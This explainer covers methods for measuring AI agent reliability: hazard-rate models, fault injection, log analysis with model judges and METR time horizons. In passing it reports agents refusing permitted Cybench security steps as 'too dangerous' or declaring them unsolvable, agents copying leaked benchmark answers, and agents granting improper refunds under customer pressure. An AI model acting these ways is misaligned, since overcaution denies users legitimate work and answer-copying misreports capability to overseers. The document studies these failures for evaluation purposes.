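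Human success rates didn't fit the constant-hazard formula. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, where the formula implies 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves 1 in 256.) Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

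In February 2026 he changed his mind about agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is the original model. With κ below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the change has large consequences:

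| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 25% |
| Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 35% |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. An airline that needs 99% reliability would do better to run short tasks many times than to extrapolate from any of these curves.

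### Does the hazard really fall?

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have one of 8 hours, and the hazard never changes during any task. The agent completes 55% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, and nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are from the easier half. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 55% success rate on two-hour tasks would imply only 9% on eight-hour tasks. The success curve therefore flattens as it would if the hazard fell during each task.

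Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it can't be ruled out from such a curve. A fitted κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, however precise the data.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant during a task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total hazard as one run of a two-hour task. So pass^2 at one hour, the rate at which both runs succeed, should equal the ordinary success rate at two hours. In the example, the agent completes 71% of one-hour tasks, and both rates are 55%. If all tasks were equally hard, pass^2 would be 0.71², or 50%. A pass^2 above the two-hour success rate would suggest that the hazard rises during the task.

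Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer of two data releases, the main analysis indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models. The analysis indicated a rising hazard for none of the ten when it included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The test also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step problem and 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step one. gpt-oss-20b scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps of a 96-step problem than on a 48-step problem. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

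These weren't agent tasks, and it is unknown whether the early steps of a long agent task are harder in the same way. Zhao also proves that final results can't settle this, because data from runs in which long tasks make their early steps harder will usually fit a model in which they don't. The remedy is to record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance, on tasks that share their first part. Someone who only wants to predict outcomes, and not to check rule-following or good conduct, therefore still needs to know where runs go wrong.

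### Reliability as several measurements

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated success is only part of reliability. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, they divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 research-assistant tasks and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

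| Dimension | How they measured it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing results, actions and costs | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Tool faults injected with 20% probability, changed data formats, five rewordings of each instruction | Most models coped with faults and formats; rewording still hurt many |
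| Predictability | Each agent's confidence in its finished work, compared with the result | Confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but separated successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | A model judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Their main conclusion is that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy improved greatly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

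Whether this counts as a lag depends on the measures. Consistency of results is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail. This is deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues want to separate reliability from capability, but it means that an agent can lose consistency by learning to do a task some of the time. An airline should read the measure alongside the success rate. Five runs are also few. An agent that succeeds by the toss of a coin should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

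The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety so that rare disasters don't disappear in an average. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. This would keep the overall score fairly flat even if agents were becoming more reliable in other ways. The low consistency of results is stronger evidence than the overall score, since that measure had plenty of room to improve.

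Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score also rewards an agent for taking similar steps in each run, which they say helps auditors but may be undesirable in creative work. The score can penalise harmless changes in the order of steps, as can requiring an exact match with a reference path.

### Planting a fault

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. No response in any run removed the error. These figures describe how failures unfold but can't give a recovery rate, because a run that fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded and so would not have been in the sample.

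To get a rate, the evaluator has to plant a known fault in some runs and compare them with clean ones. Suppose the evaluator puts a false note in the airline agent's memory saying that a basic economy ticket is ordinary economy, while the reservation correctly lists it as basic economy. The agent leaves the database in the correct state in 90 of 100 clean runs and 54 of 100 runs with the false note. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness to faults divides the second rate by the first, which gives 60%.

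The tester can use the logs to find out why the success rate fell. Suppose the agent opened the reservation in 60 of the runs with the false note, and 54 of those ended correctly. In the other 40 it trusted the note and moved a ticket that it shouldn't have. It succeeds 90% of the time after opening the reservation, as in clean runs, so its weakness is that it often doesn't check. The policy requires it to check, so the 40 failures count against it. If the tester had falsified the reservation as well, nothing in the run would have contradicted the note, and the same failures would not measure the agent's ability to recover. *SSCBench* (2026) makes the general point that two runs may have the same injected fault and the same ending, although only one agent had the evidence to correct the fault.

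Results also depend on the kind of fault. Rabanser and colleagues injected failed tool calls and login errors, which are usually easy to notice, and most models handled them well. Serval's wrong number looked like any other number, and the model never corrected it unaided. A high score on obvious faults is no reason to expect a high score on hidden ones.

The timing of a fault also matters. *ParaRecover* (2026) distinguishes errors made in the previous round from those that have already spread through several rounds. In the airline example, a false fare class is easy to correct before the agent has promised the customer a new flight, but harder afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to report which faults they introduced, when, and under what conditions.

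Clean runs, which have no fault, are the baseline for measuring recovery, but they vary too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) counts a model as recovered if its run with a fault ends in the same state as its own clean run, so that a model isn't penalized for tasks it couldn't do anyway. However, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% would mean the fault did almost no harm. The researchers also record whether the agent's next action differs from the one that failed, which shows whether it changed course but not whether the new course was better.

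Some damage can't be repaired, however well an agent responds. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates how common this is by replaying failed runs up to successive points and applying a known repair. The share of runs that could still be rescued ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for a telephone company's support desk, though the coding figure depends heavily on the definition of the repair. Without such a check, a low recovery rate may reflect the environment more than the agent.

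An agent may also recover in a way that causes problems for someone else. The run with the reversed charge ended with the right booking, so a test that compares only final states would count it as a full recovery. A recovery test should therefore apply the path rules after the fault as well as before it.

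## Reading the logs to check what a score means

When the airline agent trusted a false note, the success rate showed a failure, but only the logs showed that the agent had never opened the reservation. Log analysis makes this kind of reading systematic. Kirgis and colleagues define it as tracking and analysing an agent's inputs, actions and outputs over a whole evaluation, and they argue that an agent's score isn't credible without it. People usually make three inferences from a benchmark score, and each can be wrong.

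The inference *from score to capability* fails when the score is too high or too low for what the agent can do. In some tests of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers on a public site and copied them. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for three things in the records to show that a shortcut has inflated a score: the agent could reach the shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a file of answers doesn't raise the score if the agent then ignores the file.

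Capability doesn't imply usefulness when real work demands something the test leaves out, such as code that other people can maintain. Nor does it imply acceptable conduct, because a capable agent can do harm while carrying out a task. For example, agents in customer-service tests have charged or refunded more than twice the correct amount. Scores may not reflect such harm, since a coding agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of the project.

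The amount of evidence an analysis needs depends on which inference it tests. One confirmed case is enough to establish that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the search should miss as few candidates as possible, and people can discard the false alarms by hand. Both missed cases and false alarms can undermine a claim that a behaviour occurs in 12% of runs, or that it correlates with success.

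### From a question to validated labels

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) divides log analysis into stating the purpose, collecting the logs, exploring them, sharpening the question, building an automated judge, validating it and using the results. Its worked example starts with Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges on which agents had done unexpectedly badly. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents were weak or something else had gone wrong.

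Before reading the logs, the evaluator should check that they are complete enough to answer the question. A judge looking for cheating needs every instruction the agent received, and anyone studying how behaviour relates to success needs the result of each run. Huang's proof about events missing from a log applies here too.

The evaluator then reads a sample of the logs, some in full and others only at the start and end. Dubois and colleagues suggest including passes and failures, tasks whose results varied between runs, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench logs, some agents declined key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

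The team therefore wrote a rubric for a language model to apply, with four categories: no refusal, some refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. Good rubrics define each category, give examples of what does and doesn't count, and require the judge to cite the relevant passages. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question and narrowing it to necessary and sufficient conditions. For the airline, "Did the agent check its work?" might become "After its last change to the database, did the agent reread the reservation and compare it with the request?"

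People then label a set of logs that nobody used to write the rubric, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives

precision = logs flagged correctly / all logs flagged

recall = logs flagged correctly / all logs that contain the behaviour

Dubois and colleagues' refusal judge had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998, though refusals are fairly easy to recognise. After reviewing these results, the team widened "avoidance" to include agents that declare a challenge unsolvable, and compared the judge with the same labelled logs again. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the team had already used those logs to revise the rubric.

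Judges do much worse when the question depends on how the benchmark is meant to work. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, froze their judges' prompts before testing the judges on new logs. F1 ranged from 0.74, for GPT-5.4 looking for tasks an agent could solve by guessing, to 0.14, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 looking for broken tools. Failed commands are common in any log, and in CORE-Bench missing software packages are part of the task, so a judge can't tell a broken tool from an intended obstacle without knowing the benchmark's design.

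Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of the logs that lack the behaviour. On a labelled set of 100 logs with the behaviour and 100 without, it flags 90 correctly and 5 wrongly, so its precision is 95%. If the behaviour occurs in only 20 of 1,000 real runs, the same judge flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, and its precision is 27%. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced set for validation. This makes sense when cases are rare, but the evaluator then has to adjust the result to match the proportions in real runs. Mohl and colleagues did this by weighting each labelled log by the number of logs it represented.

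Finding no faults in a sample of logs is informative only if the sample is large enough. If 5% of logs had a fault and a human reader caught 80% of those faults, each log would have a 4% chance of revealing one. The chance of seeing none in 75 logs would be 0.96^75, or about 5%. A judge that caught only half of the faults would need about 120 logs for the same assurance. Mohl and colleagues arrive at these two sample sizes.

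### The airline benchmark re-examined

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the airline half of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern may indicate a faulty answer key, because a key that contradicts the airline's policy penalises agents that follow the policy.

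Under their rubric, a failed run counted as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had obeyed the policy, reasonably followed the customer's request, and most likely failed because of an error or ambiguity in the task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
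- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. One didn't specify which reservation to cancel.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was wrong. One upgrade tool changed the price of the ticket but not the cabin.

The average pass^5 was 20.8% across all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The other 25 tasks were faulty, so their average must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%.

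The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. The search began with tasks that agents failed, and the rubric covered only failed runs, so the review could find faults that lower scores but not faults that let bad work pass. Researchers at Amazon independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two groups disagreed about nine tasks, too few to overturn the main result.

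The judges couldn't have produced this result on their own. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the faulty ones. Deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 sound tasks and left two faulty ones.

The same logs also help in judging how useful an agent is. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge to find runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

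The outcome check would normally fail a run in which the agent gave an improper refund, but it would also fail a run in which the agent got confused and changed nothing. The difference would matter to an airline because real customers may learn that pressuring the agent works. Kirgis and colleagues go further and say that some of these agents would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are weak evidence for that, but they are a good reason to run a larger test with insistent customers before deploying such an agent.

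### Relating a behaviour to success

Once the labels are reliable, the first thing to compare is how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that fail anyway, it isn't inflating the score. If a supposed weakness is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be wrong.

The next step is a *risk ratio*, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. Suppose the judge finds that the airline agent checked its work in 80 runs, of which 60 succeeded, and didn't check in 120 runs, of which 48 succeeded. Then

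risk ratio = (60/80) / (48/120) = 0.75 / 0.40 ≈ 1.9

If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But checking may still have done nothing. The 200 runs could divide like this:

| Type of request | Succeeded, with a check | Succeeded, without a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
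| All | 60 of 80 (75%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

Within each type of request, runs with a check succeed as often as runs without one. The ratio is 1.9 only because the agent checks more often on easy requests, perhaps because hard ones use up its budget.

Causation could also run the other way. An agent can reread a changed booking only if it has managed to change one, so runs that break down early never reach that step. Statistical analysis can adjust only for differences that the evaluator has recorded, such as the task and the model.

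The judge's errors also distort the ratio. If the judge missed a quarter of the checks at random, it would count 20 of the 80 checking runs, including 15 successes, as runs without a check. The success rates would become 45/60 and 63/140, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Errors that depend on whether the run succeeded can raise or lower the ratio, so it is safer not to tell the judge the outcome.

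The evaluator could test whether checking helps by instructing the agent to check in a random half of the runs and giving it an irrelevant instruction of the same length in the rest. Shao and colleagues used this design in their security experiment to compare useful messages with placebo messages. They found opposite effects on two models, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

### Tracing a failure to one step

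Someone repairing an agent usually wants to know which step went wrong. Researchers call identifying that step *failure attribution*. They test it by giving a model the log of a failed run and comparing the step it picks with the one a person labeled.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could identify the step and the agent responsible for failed runs by teams of agents. On short logs, which averaged nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step 52% of the time and Claude Opus 5 51%. On long logs, which averaged 29 steps, both scored 36%, and the older Opus 4.8 scored 39%. The long-log results are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 such logs and that the 3-point gap is a single log. These scores are well above random guessing, but on long logs the models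 usually picked the wrong step. Opus 5 was much better at identifying the responsible agent, with 82% on the long logs.

Better methods help somewhat. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a structured analysis found the failing step in 28 to 31% of cases on another dataset, compared with 2 to 4% for a plain model judge. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier identified the failing step in 48% of short logs, while the model itself answered correctly at most 14% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to express it. However, the classifier, unlike the model, was trained on labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a log failures tend to occur.

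Missing information accounts for some of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each component of the system received as well as what it produced. A judge given the full logs and the correct answer to the task identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised the 30% to 33%.

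People also find the question hard. The annotators labeled the step independently, and their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One reason is that the first visible error may not be the cause. Suppose the airline agent wrongly notes at step 3 that a basic economy ticket is ordinary economy. At step 7 it breaks the policy by moving the booking without reading the reservation. At step 9 the refund tool returns an error. A reader skimming the log will notice step 9, which is only a consequence of the earlier mistakes.

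The choice between the other two steps depends on the definition. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest step whose error causes the failure, which would be step 3. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat a run as recoverable as long as a later step is meant to catch the mistake, so they would choose step 7. Someone improving the agent's notes needs to know about step 3, while someone adding a safeguard needs to know about step 7.

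Reruns can test either answer, but the evaluator needs several because runs vary. Suppose the agent succeeds in two of ten reruns from just before step 7, but in nine of ten when the evaluator first shows it the reservation. Then the missing lookup was probably decisive. Without such tests, statistics about where errors begin are rough, including those Wang and colleagues took from a language model's annotations.

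### Would better benchmarks be enough?

The airline case is partly a reason to write better tasks. A careful reader could have found the nine conflicts between the answer key and the policy without any logs, and they need to be fixed only once for all later models.

Other faults appear only when agents attempt the task. In one airline task, the simulated customer confused the direction of the flight. Mohl and colleagues found CORE-Bench tasks in which the agent is supposed to run research code and report the label of a line in a plot. The label is written in the plotting script, so an agent can read it there without running the code.

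They also describe two automated audits that tested whether logs help. One found more major problems when it examined logs as well as the benchmark's files. The other, BenchGuard, had a recall of 83.3% on a set of science tasks, which rose to 91.7% when it was also given full logs. On a second benchmark, where it had only summaries of the logs, the benefit was inconsistent.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee every route an agent will take, especially as agents improve. Log reading is also one of the main ways that designers learn what to fix. A well-audited benchmark needs less of it, perhaps a modest sample of logs for each new model. But even a faultless pass/fail test wouldn't have distinguished the agent that got stuck from the one that gave in to a customer.

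### Does a model judge only move the problem up a level?

Most evaluators can't read thousands of long logs, so they rely on model judges. Those judges can misread a log, and a model used to check them could misread it too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still read logs competently.

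The evidence supports using automated judges for narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found strong agreement on concrete questions about file reading and wasted resources. Judges struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required keeping track of everything it did from start to finish.

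Some narrow questions about a log can be answered without a model. Flynt describes an answer that two leading model judges scored at 0.85 or higher, although the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A few lines of code can check whether a retrieval took place.

For the remaining questions, a judge can be useful without being perfect, provided that its error rates are known. If a share p of logs contains the behaviour, then

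share flagged = recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In Mohl and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 16% when it looked for leaked answers. It would therefore flag about 16% of the logs of a benchmark with no leaks. If it flagged 25%, the estimated share of logs with leaks would be (25 − 16)/(70 − 16), or about 17%.

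With this correction, the chain of checks ends at the human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction works only if those rates are the same on the new logs, but Mohl and colleagues found that judges' performance varied widely between benchmarks. Their judges flagged almost every log from one security benchmark, apparently because its tasks involve seeking out hidden information. A new benchmark therefore needs new human labels. These are fallible too, since the reviewers often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault.

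Running a judge repeatedly doesn't replace human labels, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading very long runs and applies it to an agent that generated 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. A judge classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for 82% of them. This shows that the judge is fairly consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

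Evaluators also choose the categories, the judge and the unit of text to label, and different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. In that run, the judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have had few ideas, or it may have developed them in outputs that were labelled as something else because the rubric allowed only one label per output. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat the missing labels as weak evidence. To find out which explanation is right, evaluators would have to allow more than one label per output and have people check a sample.

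## Expressing capability as the length of task an agent can complete

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks were. An agent that handles 75% of booking changes isn't necessarily better than one that fixes 40% of software bugs, and a test that every new model passes can't show how much the newest one has improved. METR therefore places tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them (*human time*). An agent's *time horizon* is the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

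### From timed people to a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in use in early 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 single-step software actions that take people seconds, 157 longer tasks from HCAST, and the five research tasks of RE-Bench. The longest takes a person up to 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

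METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after four hours. The human time is

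(30 × 60 × 120)^(1/3) = 60 minutes

The ordinary average would be 70. The geometric mean is a better fit because people's speeds differ by multiples, so someone who takes twice as long cancels out someone who takes half as long. The calculation leaves out the fourth person.

Many tasks lack usable human completion times because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded. METR used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

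The agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2 t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The left side is the log-odds, or logit, of p, which is zero when p is 50%. α sets the agent's general level, and β sets how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the α and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

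The last step is to turn the curve around and ask which task length goes with a given probability:

t = 2^((α − ln(p / (1 − p))) / β)

Suppose the fit gives α = 5 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(5/0.6), or about 322 minutes. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386, so the horizon is 2^(3.614/0.6), or about 65 minutes. The same agent's horizon is therefore more than five hours or about one hour, depending on the reliability required. A constant-hazard model with the same 50% horizon would give 104 minutes at 80%. At 99% the fitted curve gives 1.6 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

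### What the number leaves out

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people five hours, not to how long an agent can work. If a skilled clerk needs four hours to move 150 passengers off a cancelled flight, that is a four-hour task whether the agent takes ten minutes or two days. When agents succeed on METR's tasks, they are typically several times faster than people.

The horizon also doesn't directly measure how the agent works. METR flags runs that may have cheated, and human reviewers check them and can change the score, but nothing else about the trajectory enters the fit. The measure reflects extended work only through the difficulty of the tasks. This is reasonable when a task takes people a long time because each step depends on the last. But some tasks take people a long time because they have to look things up, and a model that already knows the facts can pass those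 without much sustained work.

Like any average pass rate, a 50% horizon can hide a mixture of reliable successes and reliable failures. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the human times come from people who know nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knows the code might need far less time. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The airline therefore can't use a curve fitted to software tasks to estimate its agent's chances with those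 150 passengers.

### The record from 2025 to 2026

The first paper used 170 tasks and found that the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The new tasks changed the results for models that had already been tested. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Recent models mostly moved up and early ones moved down, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. Counting only from 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR had also switched to different testing software, but most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR thinks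 the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Date | Tasks | Leading model | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour (0.5 to 1.6) |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| March 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| November 2026 | enlarged, with longer tasks | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

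*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is the source of the March 2026 figure. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she thought this was much too cautious. But she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite was nearly saturated, meaning the model passed so many tasks that few were left to show where it started to fail. The upper end of the interval was more than twelve times the lower end.

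In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from tests of public models. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

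A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that METR had already found in January for two different starting dates, so it isn't clear evidence of a new acceleration. The result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is also near the top of the range that Cotra considered likely at the start of the year.

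### Is each doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This treats the two as equal gains, which is right only if difficulty for an agent rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve f that can bend but never fall:

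ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

All models share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty, and each model has its own α. The shape of f is determined by the data, and it is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For tasks in that interval, human time predicts very little about whether an agent will pass.

Suppose β is 0.6 and difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has then gained 0.6 × log2 10, or about 2.0, in log-odds, which is enough to raise its success rate on a given task from 50% to 88%. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast between 3 and 30 minutes, the chart would show the same tenfold improvement, but the model would have gained only 0.5 in log-odds, enough to raise its success rate from 50% to 62%.

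Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line did, by all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the fits nearly coincide. So the flat stretch mostly changes the estimated horizons of older models, and has little effect on the horizons people now argue about.

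Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α itself, an ability score that isn't expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The straight line seems to average over the flat stretch and recover each model's general ability on the suite. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures the length of task a model can complete.

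This partly supports *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay by shash42, which suggests that the horizon may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. That is probably true if the goal is only to rank models. But a score such as α has no units, and neither does the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure that combines many benchmarks. Minutes give a reader some idea of what a model can do, as long as human time predicts difficulty. It predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a low correlation between human time and success, so minutes don't mean much there.

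### How the choice of curve moves the horizon

In METR's formula, the 50% horizon of a strong agent depends heavily on the slope, β. Suppose an agent passes 75% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 14 hours if β is 0.6, and at about 27 hours if β is 0.4. When the agent passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, much of the information about the slope comes from the short ones.

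This means that failures on very short tasks can raise an agent's 50% horizon, as METR described in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

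A mistake in METR's software worked in a similar way. Until March 2026, the fit penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that predicted unseen results best was also one of the simplest, a logistic curve with a single slope for all models. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. (Nguyen and Fithian used this shared-slope version as the one to beat.)

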